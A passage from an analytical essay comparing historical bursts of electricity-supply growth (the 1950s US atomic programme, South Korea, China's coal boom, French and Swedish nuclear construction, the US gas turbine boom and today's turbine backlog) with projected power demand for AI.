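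Enrichment alone used a somewhat smaller share of American electricity. Barton's *Atomic Energy and the Ohio River* reports that the AEC estimated its three complexes would need 47.2 TWh a year at full capacity, more than France generated in 1950. That is 6.8% of American use in 1956. Reading notes on two histories by Richard Rhodes, *Making of the Atomic Bomb; Dark Sun*, give 6.7% for the whole AEC in 1957, when the Census series gives 8.2%. The two figures evidently rest on different definitions of the programme, and a peak of 7 to 9% covers both.

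The steepest rise was in 1955, when the nuclear program's electricity use grew by 23.5 TWh, or 4.3% of all the electricity Americans had used the year before. A change in the Census Bureau's classification that year may account for some of the jump. The same percentage of today's American supply would average more than 21 GW. Anthropic's estimate for American AI implies about 12 GW of new capacity a year up to 2028, which would draw less than that even at full load all year. Relative to the size of its grid, the United States has therefore already absorbed a new industrial load faster than Anthropic's estimate implies for AI.

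Private companies provided much of the new supply. A group of utilities built a plant at Joppa, Illinois, to supply three-eighths of Paducah's electricity, while TVA, which also powered Oak Ridge, was to provide the other five-eighths from its new Shawnee plant. For Portsmouth, which needed 1,800 MW, the AEC asked fifteen private power companies to build generating plants jointly, and TIME reported that they "jumped at the chance".

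Their joint company, the Ohio Valley Electric Corporation (OVEC), was formed on 1 October 1952 and signed a 25-year contract with the AEC two weeks later, according to OVEC. It built two coal plants, Kyger Creek in Ohio (1,086 MW) and Clifty Creek in Indiana (1,304 MW). Gridinfo's *Kyger Creek* gives February 1955 as that plant's start date, 28 months after the contract. Five of Clifty Creek's six units started in 1955 and the last in 1956, according to OVEC. All eleven units at the two plants have the same 217 MW rating, so the builders could repeat one design.

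The enrichment plant was ready before its power stations. Its first section started up in 1954 and the whole plant was running by March 1956, according to *Portsmouth background*. For some months, at least, it must have drawn on other power stations in the region. The AEC had planned for this. When it looked for the Paducah site in 1950, it wanted places that could supply 330 MW immediately and 750 to 1,000 MW from new plants later. In the search that led to Portsmouth, the Ohio Valley was the only region with enough interim power.

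The AEC also favoured the Ohio Valley partly because local industry could absorb the surplus electricity if the AEC stopped needing it. The nuclear programme's electricity use did fall by two-thirds between 1956 and 1970, to 1.2% of the national total. The last of the government's power agreement with OVEC ended in 2003, and the utilities that sponsored the company now take all its output.

### What priority shortened

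The table compares the three programmes with American growth in two periods when most demand came from ordinary customers. Its construction times end when power was first produced.

| Electricity produced or used | Start | End | Growth per year | Construction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1928–1940 | 5 TWh | 48 TWh | 21% | Dnieper dam, 5 years |
| United States, 1939–1944 | 163 TWh | 284 TWh | 11.7% | Grand Coulee, 8 years |
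| American nuclear programme, 1950–1956 | 3.8 TWh | 60.7 TWh | 59% | Kyger Creek, 28 months from contract |
| United States, 1902–1912 | 6 TWh | 25 TWh | 15% | |
| United States without the nuclear programme, 1950–1956 | 393 TWh | 629 TWh | 8.2% | |

American electricity use grew faster between 1902 and 1912, without a national programme, than during the war, though from a far smaller base. In the 1950s the nuclear programme raised national electricity growth from 8.2 to 9.7% a year. State direction could multiply the electricity supply to one favoured customer very quickly, but it changed the growth of the whole system much less. The Soviet Union comes closest to an exception, and it had foreign technology to copy.

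Priority saved the most time before construction started. The AEC's production director asked for a list of possible sites on 31 July 1950, the commissioners chose Paducah on 18 October, and crews were at work early in 1951. The director estimated that considering only land the government already owned saved up to six months. Money also came quickly. OVEC set out to borrow $420 million, one of the largest private utility financings until then, and its long contract with the government must have reassured lenders.

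Even an urgent project could be built quickly only if the equipment was available. At Oak Ridge during the war, builders started on the first boiler of a 238 MW power house in October 1943 and had the first turbine in service by mid-April 1944, according to the K-25 Atomic History Center. That was fast, but the six months exclude the time factories needed to make the boilers and turbines. A government can give a project priority for such equipment, but other buyers then wait longer. The atomic complexes of the 1950s placed similar demands on industry, taking 34% of a year's American stainless steel production, according to Rhodes.

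Labour and local politics still caused delays. Paducah needed 12,000 construction workers at its peak, and a government survey found 600 rooms for them to rent. Strikes became so frequent that in September 1951 the AEC's chairman appealed to the unions in person. According to History Associates, the search for the next site lasted until August 1952, seven months after President Truman authorised the expansion. Business and civic groups in Louisville protested against an atomic plant. Unions in Cincinnati insisted on double pay for the second shift, which would have cost about $64 million. The AEC settled for its third choice, Portsmouth, where jobs were scarce and people wanted the plant.

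## Countries whose electricity supply grew fastest

Emergency programmes multiplied the supply to one favoured customer, but the fastest growth of whole national systems came mostly in peacetime, in industrialising countries. The table compares the main cases since the Second World War. The figures for Japan, for the world and for China in 2012 are approximate.

| Electricity output | Start | End | Growth per year | Doubling time | Average yearly addition |
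|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1950–1973 | 334 TWh | 1,864 TWh | 7.8% | 9.3 years | 67 TWh (7.6 GW) |
| Japan, 1960–1973 | 103 TWh | 440 TWh | 11.8% | 6.2 years | 26 TWh (3 GW) |
| South Korea, 1970–1980 | 9 TWh | 37 TWh | 15% | 5 years | 2.8 TWh (0.3 GW) |
| South Korea, 1980–2000 | 37 TWh | 266 TWh | 10.3% | 7 years | 11 TWh (1.3 GW) |
| China, 2000–2012 | 1,370 TWh | 5,000 TWh | 11.4% | 6.4 years | 300 TWh (35 GW) |
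| World, 1950–1970 | 1,000 TWh | 5,000 TWh | 8.4% | 8.6 years | 200 TWh (23 GW) |

The American figures come from the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2011* and *Monthly Energy Review October 2004*. In a broader Census Bureau series that starts earlier, the total rose from 275 TWh in 1945 to 1,642 TWh in 1970. That is 7.4% a year, so American electricity use doubled every nine or ten years.

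Japan's electricity consumption grew faster, from a smaller base. Consumption per person rose from 1,102 kWh in 1960 to 4,067 kWh in 1973, or 10.6% a year, according to IndexMundi's *Japan*, which uses IEA data. The population also grew, from about 93 to 108 million, so national consumption rose by nearly 12% a year. The growth ended abruptly with the 1973 oil crisis, and two years later consumption per person was slightly lower than before the crisis.

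South Korea kept up fast growth for longer. Its electricity output rose from 9 TWh in 1970 to 266 TWh in 2000, or almost 12% a year, based on the sum of output by source in *Korea, Republic of*, an International Atomic Energy Agency country profile. Average growth slowed from 15% a year in the 1970s to 11% in the 1980s and 9.5% in the 1990s, while the average yearly addition rose from 2.8 TWh in the 1970s to 16 TWh in the 1990s.

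Capacity had grown even faster in the 1960s. South Korea had 367 MW of power plants at the end of 1961 and 4,272 MW in 1973, according to *Electricity Pricing in Korea* (Hill, 1990), an Oak Ridge National Laboratory study. That is growth of 22.7% a year, a doubling every 3.4 years, and slightly faster than Soviet output grew between 1928 and 1940. Electricity supply grew faster still in some Persian Gulf oil exporters. Saudi Arabia's output rose roughly tenfold in the 1970s, to about 20 TWh a year, which is growth of about 26% a year.

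### How South Korea did it

South Korea had little money, few engineers and almost no fuel of its own apart from low-quality coal and some hydropower, so it bought or borrowed most of what it lacked. *National Power Grid Development Project for Stable Power Supply* (Yim, Jung and Park, 2012) describes this from the perspective of the national utility, KEPCO. American advisers helped to draw up the first national grid plan in 1962, foreign loans paid for much of the construction, and the equipment came from abroad. A foreign contractor built the first nuclear reactor, which started up in 1978, and handed it over as a finished plant. Korean companies learned to make more of the equipment only as the system grew.

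Some of South Korea's early gains needed no new power stations. In 1961 the grid lost nearly 30% of its electricity, much of it to theft. KEPCO raised line voltages, replaced old equipment and fined people who tapped the wires. Losses fell to 18% by 1966, a one-time gain that gave paying customers 17% more electricity from each unit generated.

By Hill's figures, KEPCO also charged enough for electricity to pay for nearly half of its investment between 1967 and 1973. Many poor countries held prices too low to do this. Private companies built about 40% of the capacity added from 1962 to 1973. There was always enough demand because the economy was growing by nearly 10% a year.

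### China's coal expansion

China is the only very large system that has grown as fast as the small ones. *Developments in China's coal-fired power sector* (Minchener, 2010), a study for the IEA Clean Coal Centre, reports that China's output rose from about 1,370 TWh in 2000 to 3,433 TWh in 2008, or 12% a year. The largest annual increase in that period was 422 TWh in 2007, equivalent to 48 GW of average output and six times what the United States added in a typical year between 1950 and 1973. Growth slowed during the financial crisis and then recovered.

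More than four-fifths of the electricity came from thermal plants, nearly all of which burned coal. China's total capacity grew by 19 GW in 2002, 66 GW in 2005 and 114 GW in 2006, the peak year. The size of the peak is uncertain. World Nuclear News' *China boosts generating capacity in 2006* (2007) gives 102 GW, from an announcement by the industry's newspaper. Plant closures can't explain the difference, since Minchener's figure of 114 GW already subtracts them.

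China's thermal generating capacity grew by about a quarter in 2006. Minchener's tables give a net increase of either 93 or 99 GW, and the lower figure fits better with his other data. Adding back the 2.9 GW of small plants that closed puts gross additions at 96 GW, which is also how much coal-fired generating equipment Chinese factories made that year.

China had eight main boiler makers and six main steam turbine makers, but three groups, Dongfang, Harbin and Shanghai Electric, held over 70% of the market. Shanghai's turbine works made 36 GW of turbines in 2006, more than any other turbine works in the world.

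The advanced designs were mostly foreign. The government wanted Chinese factories to build modern plants, so Siemens, Alstom, Hitachi, Mitsubishi and others licensed their designs or set up joint ventures. At first they also supplied the parts that were hardest to make. In 2004 Harbin ordered the main components of twelve 600 MW turbines from Mitsubishi, including blades and rotors, then made the remaining parts and assembled the machines itself.

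Chinese power companies increasingly ordered the same few sizes of boiler. By May 2008 they had 84 boilers of 1,000 MW and another 60 of 600 or 660 MW on order or under construction, all designed to run at very high temperature and pressure to get more electricity from each ton of coal. Minchener puts the cost of large Chinese plants at about 3,500 yuan per kilowatt, far below Western costs. He attributes this to generally lower production costs and to what the factories learned by building so many units.

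Standard designs don't explain how the boom began, because half of the 101 GW increase in thermal capacity between 2003 and 2005 was in units of 100 MW or less. Planners in Beijing already favoured large, efficient units but could not yet enforce the policy. Local governments owned many of the small plants, and grid operators gave every plant an equal share of the load however much coal it wasted. The capacity of small units began to shrink only in 2006. In 2000, the planners expected the country to have 600 GW of total capacity in 2010, but it passed that level in 2006.

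A coal unit in China now takes between two and three years to build, judging from the capacity under construction and the recent rate of completion. About 204 GW was under construction in mid-2026, according to *Built for backup, contracted to run* (Qin and Shearer, 2026), from the research groups CREA and Global Energy Monitor. Its figures, combined with the 78 GW that CREA's *Built to peak* gives for 2025, imply that builders completed about 87 GW in the twelve months to June 2026. Dividing 204 by 87 gives an average of 2.3 years, assuming that work proceeds steadily and few projects have stalled. Getting permits takes additional time, since most plants that started up in 2026 date from a surge of approvals in 2022 and 2023.

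New designs did not take much longer during the original boom. Harbin ordered parts in 2004 for China's first four 1,000 MW boilers of the most advanced type. Ten units of that type, some of them smaller than 1,000 MW, were running by the end of 2007.

The plants soon ran for fewer hours. Dividing Minchener's thermal output by average capacity gives about 5,900 hours in 2004, or two-thirds of the year, and 4,800 hours in 2008. In the first half of 2026, the average coal plant ran for 1,998 hours, or 46% of the time. Another 274 GW of coal capacity has permits or is under construction. Qin and Shearer calculate that the average would fall to 3,680 hours a year by 2030 if builders finish all of it and coal output stays at its 2025 level.

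Coal capacity is no longer a good guide to the growth of China's electricity supply. Carbon Brief's *Why China is still building new coal* found no correlation between the coal capacity China adds in a year and the change in its coal output. *New coal plants hit '10-year' global high in 2025* (Lempriere, 2026) reports that the world added nearly 100 GW of coal plants in 2025, 95% of them in China and India, yet coal-fired output fell by 0.6%. Wind and solar power now provide much of the growth, and the Chinese government pays coal plants partly for being available when the grid needs them.

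Recent construction shows that China's coal-plant industry can still complete nearly as much capacity in a year as it did at the 2006 peak, even though the country now has little need for more coal-fired electricity. Few other industries could supply firm power on that scale.

### Why large economies grow more slowly

A small country can add a lot of capacity relative to its existing supply because it buys the equipment from foreign factories, and its orders take up only a small share of their output. South Korea added 3.9 GW between 1961 and 1973, while the Shanghai turbine works made nine times as much in 2006 alone. A very large country has to make most of its equipment at home, so its boiler and turbine factories must expand along with its power stations.

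China's growth shows that size alone does not prevent a country's electricity supply from growing fast. In 2000 China generated about as much electricity as the United States had in the late 1960s. Over the next eight years Chinese output grew by 12% a year, whereas American output grew by less than 5% a year in the eight years after 1970. The oil crisis accounts for some of the difference, but demand probably mattered more. China was building the kinds of steel mills, housing and export factories that richer countries already had. The United States had already built most of its own. Its output could grow that fast again only if people found large new uses for electricity, and AI could become one.

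China, like the Soviet Union before it, could expand its electricity supply by copying foreign technology. A country at the technological frontier has to develop better power plants itself and pay for the mistakes it makes in the process.

World growth is also slower because it averages over countries whose fast periods come at different times. Japan's boom was over before China's began. Even in the 1950s and 1960s, when the United States, Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union were all expanding quickly, world output grew by only 8 to 9% a year. *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source of new energy* (Evans and Nam, 2026) reports Energy Institute data showing that output grew by about 3%, or 940 TWh, in 2025. That was still more than four times the average yearly addition between 1950 and 1970. Data centres accounted for about 15% of the increase, even though the Energy Institute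 puts their total use at 788 TWh, far above the IEA's 485 TWh.

World electricity supply has doubled in ten years before, when the total was less than a sixth of today's. Only systems that started small, such as South Korea's in the 1970s, have doubled in five years.

### American growth, past and forecast

The growth forecast for American electricity demand is modest in percentage terms by historical standards. In *How unprecedented is power demand growth in the United States?*, Ritchie compared the record since 1950 with a McKinsey forecast in which demand grows by about 3.5% a year until 2040. Growth exceeded 5% in most years of the 1950s and 1960s and often came close to 10%, and even in the 1970s and 1980s it was usually 3 to 4%. The present increase looks dramatic because output barely grew for fifteen years after 2005.

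In absolute terms the forecast is far outside American experience. Growth of 3.5% a year would mean adding 150 TWh a year at first and 250 TWh by 2040, or 17 to 29 average GW. Ritchie puts the yearly additions of the 1950s and 1960s at about 40 TWh and those of the following three decades at closer to 100 TWh. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's table shows a flatter path. The average was 43 TWh a year in the 1950s and 78 TWh in the 1960s, and it stayed near 75 TWh in each of the next three decades. (The average for the 1980s is too high, because the agency began to count more power plants in 1989.)

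On those figures, the forecast requires annual output to grow every year for fifteen years by two to three times the yearly average of the country's best decade. Output has risen by more than 150 TWh in single years, but usually because it was recovering from a fall. In 2010, it rose by 175 TWh after dropping by 169 TWh in the recession the year before. China's output grew by an average of about 300 TWh a year from 2000 to 2012, so one country has already achieved annual increases as large as the forecast requires.

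Anthropic's estimate for American AI implies adding 8 average GW a year, slightly more than the whole country added in a typical year between 1950 and 1973. If the United States returned to the 7.8% annual growth of that period, it would need about 39 average GW of new supply in the first year. The 100 GW of capacity a year that OpenAI's Lehane proposed would supply about that much, before subtracting retiring plants.

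## Nuclear construction in France and Sweden

France moved most of its electricity supply to nuclear power within about fifteen years, the fastest reactor programme any country has carried out. During the 1980s the number of French reactors in commercial operation rose from 15 to 55, according to Works in Progress' *Liberté, égalité, radioactivité* (2025). South Korea and China expanded their supply to keep up with booming economies, but France was already rich and built largely to reduce its dependence on imported oil, which met 70% of its energy needs when prices jumped in 1973.

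### Orders, connections and output

In 1974 the government of Prime Minister Pierre Messmer committed France to a long series of pressurised water reactors. Accounts of the first orders under this Messmer Plan differ. Works in Progress counts 16 reactors ordered in 1974 alone, while *L'énergie des Français depuis 80 ans*, a company history by the national utility EDF, gives 13 plants over two years. Grubler (2009), in *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000*, puts the plan at about 13 GW over two years. That figure fits well with the construction dates in the IAEA's *France* (2020), which show that work on 14 reactors with a combined capacity of 12.7 GW began between November 1974 and July 1976.

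The table counts pressurised water reactors from the same list of dates.

| Year | Construction starts | Grid connections | Capacity connected (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1975 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 1976 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1977 | 5 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 1978 | 5 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 1979 | 9 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 1980 | 6 | 7 | 6.3 |
| 1981 | 2 | 8 | 7.3 |
| 1982 | 4 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 1983 | 1 | 4 | 3.6 |
| 1984 | 3 | 6 | 6.3 |
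| 1985 | 1 | 4 | 4.9 |
| 1986 | 0 | 5 | 6.2 |
| 1987 | 0 | 4 | 4.8 |
| 1988 | 1 | 2 | 2.6 |
| 1989 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1990 | 0 | 3 | 3.9 |

Before the plan existed, EDF had already ordered the six reactors that started up in 1977–1979. The plan's own reactors began delivering electricity in March 1980, and 15 were connected in under 18 months. The peak year was 1981, with eight connections. The year 1986 would rank slightly higher by capacity if it included Superphénix, an experimental 1.2 GW breeder reactor that technical faults kept idle for much of its short life. From 1980 to 1988 France connected an average of 4.7 reactors, or 4.9 GW, a year.

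French nuclear output rose from 60 TWh in 1980 to over 300 TWh in 1990, according to Our World in Data's *France opened a flurry of nuclear power plants*. That is an increase of about 24 TWh (2.7 average GW) per year, or roughly 430 kWh per person for a population of about 55 million. The annual increase equaled almost a tenth of France's electricity consumption in 1980, which Global Chance's *Nuclear Power*, a critical French study, puts at 249 TWh. Consumption rose by only 100 TWh over the decade, so most of the new nuclear output replaced other sources or was exported. By 2000, reactors supplied nearly 80% of French electricity.

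### Sweden's smaller and faster programme

According to Qvist and Brook, Sweden added an average of 652 kWh of nuclear electricity per person per year from 1975 to 1986, 50% more than France added in the 1980s. Sweden's rate ranged from 336 kWh in the slowest five years to 740 kWh in the fastest five.

Swedish engineers designed nine of the country's twelve reactors without foreign licences, although American experiments had already proved the principle. Research began in 1962 and the first construction in 1966, and the typical reactor took 5.7 years to build. Sweden's total electricity consumption doubled between 1970 and 1986, and electricity use for heating rose from 4.7 to 25.8 TWh a year, while the supply of oil products fell by 40%.

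The Swedish programme was small in absolute terms. Sweden had just over eight million people, so 652 kWh per person amounts to 5.4 TWh a year, less than one large reactor produces. Sweden set the national per-person record without ever finishing reactors at a rate of one a year.

### How France built dozens of reactors at once

The French programme had a single customer, EDF, a state monopoly that bought, operated and largely engineered its own power stations, so it didn't depend on a contractor to manage construction. For years EDF had fought with the Atomic Energy Commission (CEA), the state's nuclear research body, which wanted a French gas-cooled design. EDF won in 1970 and chose a reactor that the American company Westinghouse had already developed. Framatome, the main French reactor maker, built it under licence, initially modelling it on the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania.

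EDF then ordered nearly identical reactors in batches, with 18 units of 900 MW in one series and ten in the next. Engineers who thought of an improvement had to save it for a later series. Grubler quotes Marcel Boiteux, EDF's long-time head, recalling the rule as "Right now, we change nothing." Suppliers could expect years of repeat work, which justified new production lines and permanent teams.

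EDF also had a list of pre-screened sites, and until 1979 it did not need an environmental impact assessment for each one. Local taxes gave host towns a direct financial interest in the plants. In Avoine, which hosted EDF's first reactors, yearly revenue grew from tens of thousands of francs to nine million. When the people of Golfech voted against a plant in 1975, EDF kept negotiating and eventually promised the region 10 million francs a year during construction. Building began there in 1982.

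EDF, the CEA and government experts worked out safety rules in private talks. This kept requirements stable while reactors were under construction, and opponents had few ways to challenge a project in court or parliament. The arrangement also left little independent oversight. Grubler found no documented case between 1970 and 1999 in which a regulator acted against the dominant state institutions. He doubts that other countries could reproduce these arrangements, or that France still could.

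Money was less of an obstacle than it would have been for a private builder. The programme cost about 400 billion francs in 1993 prices, excluding interest during construction, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in France* (2026). EDF paid half from its own funds and borrowed 42% commercially, and the state contributed the rest.

### One factory and one press

Framatome's factory at Saint-Marcel in Burgundy opened in 1975 to make the heaviest parts, including steam generators and pressure vessels, the thick steel containers that hold reactor cores. A pressure vessel's largest sections begin as hot ingots of up to several hundred tonnes, which only a few presses in the world can shape.

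Works in Progress reports that the French programme relied on a 9,000-ton press that made four to five identical pressure-vessel shells a year. The tonnage is doubtful, because the 9,000-ton press at the Le Creusot forge entered service only in 2014, according to *Inauguration de la nouvelle presse 9000 tonnes* (2014), a press kit from AREVA, which then owned the forge. That press replaced a 7,500-ton press from 1954, and the forge also had an 11,300-ton press of unstated age. The output figure is plausible. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Heavy Manufacturing of Power Plants*, a large modern press that also does other work commonly makes about four vessels a year and could make more.

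If each vessel takes one shell, such a press limits a country without other suppliers to four or five reactors a year, however many construction crews it has. That means about 4 GW a year with 900 MW reactors and about 6 GW with the 1,300 MW models that France adopted later. The French average of 4.7 connections a year is close to this limit. Connections in a single year could exceed it because reactors begun in different years were sometimes finished in the same year.

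A country can raise the limit on large forgings, but doing so takes years. Japan Steel Works, the best-known maker of large nuclear forgings, increased its capacity from four vessels a year in 2007 to twelve by early 2011, after investing more than $800 million and installing a second 14,000-ton press. France now faces the problem again because its newer reactors are larger. Framatome still buys the biggest forgings abroad and plans a workshop at Le Creusot that would double its capacity (Framatome, 2025). The company requested a grid connection for the workshop in October 2024 and needs it by 2029 to begin testing the machines.

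### The lag and the rate

French reactors took an average of 76 months from the start of construction to the first grid connection, compared with 108 months for a sample of American reactors. Reactors in the early 900 MW series took about 65 months, and those in the last series, of 1,500 MW, took 126. So even with a proven design and a willing government, new reactors supplied no electricity until more than five years after the decision to build them.

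The rate depended on how many reactors were under construction at the same time:

reactors completed per year = reactors under construction ÷ years to build one

At the end of 1979, France had 33 pressurised water reactors under construction. Dividing by a construction time of 6.3 years gives 5.2 reactors a year, close to the average of 5.1 a year that France connected to the grid from 1980 to 1986. Halving the construction time would have doubled this rate if crews and sites were the constraint, but if forging capacity was the constraint, the first reactors would have been finished sooner without any increase in the number completed each year.

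A six-year construction time matters much more when demand grows very fast. If electricity supply had to double every year and every plant took six years to build, the capacity under construction would have to be 63 times the capacity in operation.

### Why France slowed down

The lag also meant that EDF had to order reactors before it knew what demand would be. In 1973 the government's nuclear advisory commission forecast that France would use 750 TWh of electricity in 2000, but actual consumption was about 430 TWh. The original plan envisaged as many as 170 reactors by 2000, enough to meet demand growth of 7% a year. Forecasters lowered their figures after the oil crisis, but not by enough. In 1979 they still expected consumption of at least 400 TWh in 1990, and it reached only 349 TWh.

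Construction starts fell from six in 1980 to two in 1981. The government cut the orders planned for 1982 and 1983 from nine reactors to six, and from 1984 it limited new orders to one a year. In the early 1980s EDF's debt was about twice its annual revenue. EDF did not cancel any reactor it had ordered, according to Global Chance, whereas American utilities cancelled 138. Grid connections therefore stayed high for years after construction starts fell.

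France found uses for much of the surplus. Builders put electric heating in two-thirds of new homes, and net exports reached about 77 TWh a year. Many reactors also ran below full power when demand was low. Reactor makers had few orders left, and these had to be spread over many years to preserve jobs and skills. Larger designs, rising costs and stricter safety rules after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl slowed construction further.

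France has lost much of its expertise in building reactors. Flamanville 3, the first French reactor in a new series, took 17 years to reach the grid after construction began in December 2007. EDF hopes to pour the first concrete for its next reactor in 2027 and start it up in 2038. The record of the 1980s is therefore a poor guide to what French industry could build today.

### China's current programme

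China is the only country now building reactors on the scale France once did, and it learned partly from France. Framatome transferred the plans for its 900 MW reactor in the 1990s. Chinese companies modified the design, made more of the parts in China, and now operate 22 reactors of that type.

In May 2026 China had 36 reactors under construction, totaling 38.9 GW, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *China's nuclear power capacity nearly doubled since 2016* (2026). Builders started building six reactors in 2025 and two in the first five months of 2026. Chinese reactors completed between 2012 and 2021 took an average of six years to build, compared with about nine worldwide, and according to reporting from 2024, Chinese builders take five to seven years. Like EDF, they build reactors in batches, with six to ten in each Chinese batch.

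If China's 36 reactors take six years each to build, it would complete six a year, or 6.5 GW. That is more than France averaged in the 1980s but less than France connected in 1981. China completed much less in recent years, with only 1.1 GW in 2025, because those completions reflect decisions made years earlier. The pace should increase. China approved 41 reactors between 2022 and 2025, according to Yicai's *China Is on Track to Being World’s Top Nuclear Energy Producer* (2026). It approved another eight in July 2026, just after its capacity passed France's, according to IntelliNews' *China expands nuclear build as capacity overtakes France* (2026). If construction starts catch up with approvals, China could complete about ten reactors a year in the 2030s, which would beat the French record.

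China's programme is small relative to its population. Reactors with 6.5 GW of capacity would generate about 37 kWh a year for each person in China, less than a tenth of what France added per person each year. The supply of pressure vessels doesn't seem to limit the programme, since Chinese manufacturers can make about ten sets of vessels and steam generators a year and plan to reach twenty. The government chooses how many reactors to approve, and it can add coal, wind and solar power much faster than nuclear.

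### Scaling the French rate

The United States would have to add about 17 average GW a year to match the French rate per person, twice what Anthropic's estimate implies for American AI. Matching the French rate as a share of existing electricity supply would take almost three times as much, 49 average GW a year, because Americans today use far more electricity per person than the French did in 1980. That is more than the 40 average GW that OpenAI's proposed target would deliver.

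Scaled to the world's population, the French rate would add about 400 average GW a year. That is 11% of present electricity supply and twice what *Situational Awareness* projects for AI between 2028 and 2030. The Swedish rate of 1975–1986, applied to the world of 2014, would add nearly 540 average GW a year if scaled by population but only about 170 if scaled by economic output. Qvist and Brook used economic output for their main estimates, which is more sensible because building reactors takes capital and skilled labour that poor countries lack.

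They also had reasons to think the historical rates could be repeated. Countries can now buy finished designs instead of developing their own, and nearly all those that use a lot of energy already have nuclear regulators. The eight reactors that China, India and South Korea connected between 2012 and early 2014 took a median of 5.1 years to build, less time than Sweden's reactors had taken.

But existing suppliers could not support any of these world rates. Based on World Nuclear Association figures, manufacturers in Japan, South Korea, China and Russia can make roughly 40 sets of heavy reactor components a year in total. Some of those figures are old, and few of the factories are running at full capacity. Adding 400 average GW a year would take about 450 large reactors a year, and even 170 average GW would take about 190. A reactor of the French programme's generation needed 2,000 tonnes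 of forgings, and the newest designs need about twice that.

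## Gas turbines: the boom of 2000 and the backlog since 2024

France needed about six years to build a reactor even in highly favourable conditions. A large gas-fired plant takes two to three years to build and supplies firm power, so countries that need electricity quickly often turn to gas turbines. The United States did so around 2000, in the largest burst of power plant construction in its history. Buyers around the world are now seeking turbines again, but manufacturers have few left to sell for delivery before 2030.

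### How gas turbines work and why they are hard to make

A gas turbine compresses air, burns fuel in it and lets the hot gas expand through rows of blades, which turn a shaft connected to the compressor and a generator. Heavy-duty turbines, the type designed for power stations, weigh hundreds of tonnes, and the biggest produce more than 500 MW. On its own, one converts about 40% of the fuel's energy into electricity, and its exhaust leaves at around 600°C. A combined-cycle plant uses that exhaust to make steam for a second turbine, which produces about half as much power as the first and raises efficiency to around 60%.

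Combined-cycle gas plants are quick to build because most of the work happens in factories. The turbine arrives nearly complete, and the exhaust boiler comes in large modules. The site also needs no coal yard or reactor containment, and the owner can start selling power from the gas turbines while crews finish the steam section.

The hardest parts to make are the first rows of rotating blades and the fixed vanes that direct gas onto them. The gas reaches about 1,500°C, but the nickel alloys in the blades melt at roughly 1,350°C. Cooling air flowing through narrow channels inside the blades and a thin ceramic coating on their surface keep them from melting. The blades must also resist slow stretching, which in ordinary metal happens largely along the boundaries between crystals. The most heavily loaded blades are therefore each made as a single crystal, which has no such boundaries.

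To cast a single-crystal turbine blade, a foundry makes a ceramic core in the shape of the cooling channels, moulds wax around it and builds a ceramic shell over the wax. Workers melt out the wax, pour in molten alloy under vacuum and draw the mould slowly out of the furnace, so the metal solidifies from one end. A narrow spiral passage lets through only one crystal, which grows to fill the mould. Workers then dissolve the core, drill cooling holes, apply the coatings and inspect the blade. They scrap it if a stray crystal has formed or the core has shifted.

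Few companies can do this for large turbines. Two American firms, Howmet Aerospace and Precision Castparts, dominate the business and also supply jet engine makers. The rotor's discs and shafts need large forgings, some of which come from forges that also make reactor parts. Bloomberg Government's *GE Vernova and Trump Team in Talks on Making More Gas Turbines* (2026) counts three companies that sell the finished turbines worldwide. They are GE Vernova, which was General Electric's power business until 2024, Siemens Energy of Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries of Japan. South Korea's Doosan Enerbility is becoming a fourth.

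### The American boom and bust

In the 1990s the United States opened its wholesale electricity markets to companies that were not regulated utilities. These merchant developers built plants without guaranteed customers, hoping to profit from market prices. Gas was cheap, credit was easy to get, and price spikes in the Midwest in 1998 and in California in 2000 suggested that the country was short of power. The table gives EIA's figures for American gas-fired plants, with increases net of closures and fuel switching.

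| Year | Gas-fired capacity at year end (GW) | Increase (GW) | Electricity from gas (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 195 | 15 | 556 |
| 2000 | 220 | 24 | 601 |
| 2001 | 253 | 33 | 639 |
| 2002 | 313 | 60 | 691 |
| 2003 | 355 | 43 | 650 |
| 2004 | 371 | 16 | 710 |

In the peak year, 2002, American capacity from all sources grew by 57 GW, or 6.7%. Growth at the same rate today would add 86 GW a year, not far below the 100 GW of gross annual additions that OpenAI's Lehane proposed.

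General Electric supplied more than half of the turbines, and Siemens was its main rival. Developers worried more about missing the boom than about overbuilding, so they paid to reserve places in the production queue, often before they had a site or a permit. Calpine, the most ambitious of them, had about 200 turbines on order at one point.

The boom ended soon after the energy trader Enron collapsed in December 2001. Lenders stopped financing merchant plants, and so much new capacity had arrived that power prices fell in many regions. Developers cancelled orders, forfeited deposits and abandoned some half-built plants. Construction stayed high in 2003 only because most of the plants being built that year were already well advanced when the boom ended. NRG and Mirant, two of the largest merchant companies, went bankrupt in 2003, and Calpine followed in 2005.

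The new plants ran far less than their owners had planned. Gas-fired capacity grew by 151 GW between the end of 2000 and the end of 2004, but annual output from gas rose by only 109 TWh, or an average of 12 GW. The capacity factor of all gas plants fell from about 33% to 22%. Some of the new plants displaced older, less efficient ones, so they ran more than these averages suggest. But the price of gas nearly quadrupled between 1999 and 2005, and coal plants were cheaper to run. The fleet became fully useful only after shale drilling made gas cheap again around 2010.

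The gas boom was the fastest addition of firm capacity in American history, but it added little energy for its size. The United States gained 3 average GW of output a year from nearly 38 GW of gas plants, while France in the 1980s gained 2.7 average GW of nuclear output a year by connecting about 5 GW of reactors annually. Much of the difference came from demand, since the American plants could have produced several times as much if there had been buyers at that price.

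### The backlog since 2024

Construction of American gas plants reached its low point in 2024, just as turbine orders revived. S&P Global analysts Levitt and Giuffre put American orders for large turbines at 14 GW that year, the most in two decades, and at 18 GW in the first half of 2025. Worldwide, orders rose by 70% in 2025, according to the IEA.

GE Vernova (2026) reported 116 GW under contract at the end of June, up from 100 GW three months earlier. Only 53 GW were firm orders, and the other 63 GW were slot reservations, similar to the fees of 2000. In early 2026 the company's chief executive, Scott Strazik, described customers who had put down 20 to 25% of the turbine contract but did not yet have a construction contractor and, in some cases, were unsure of their fuel supply.

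The other two makers' order books are also filling up. Siemens Energy had a backlog of 69 GW in August and quoted a wait of about three years (Jaffe 2026, *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*). The same article gives Mitsubishi's backlog of large turbines as 35 GW in one place and 32 GW in another, up from 23 GW in 2025.

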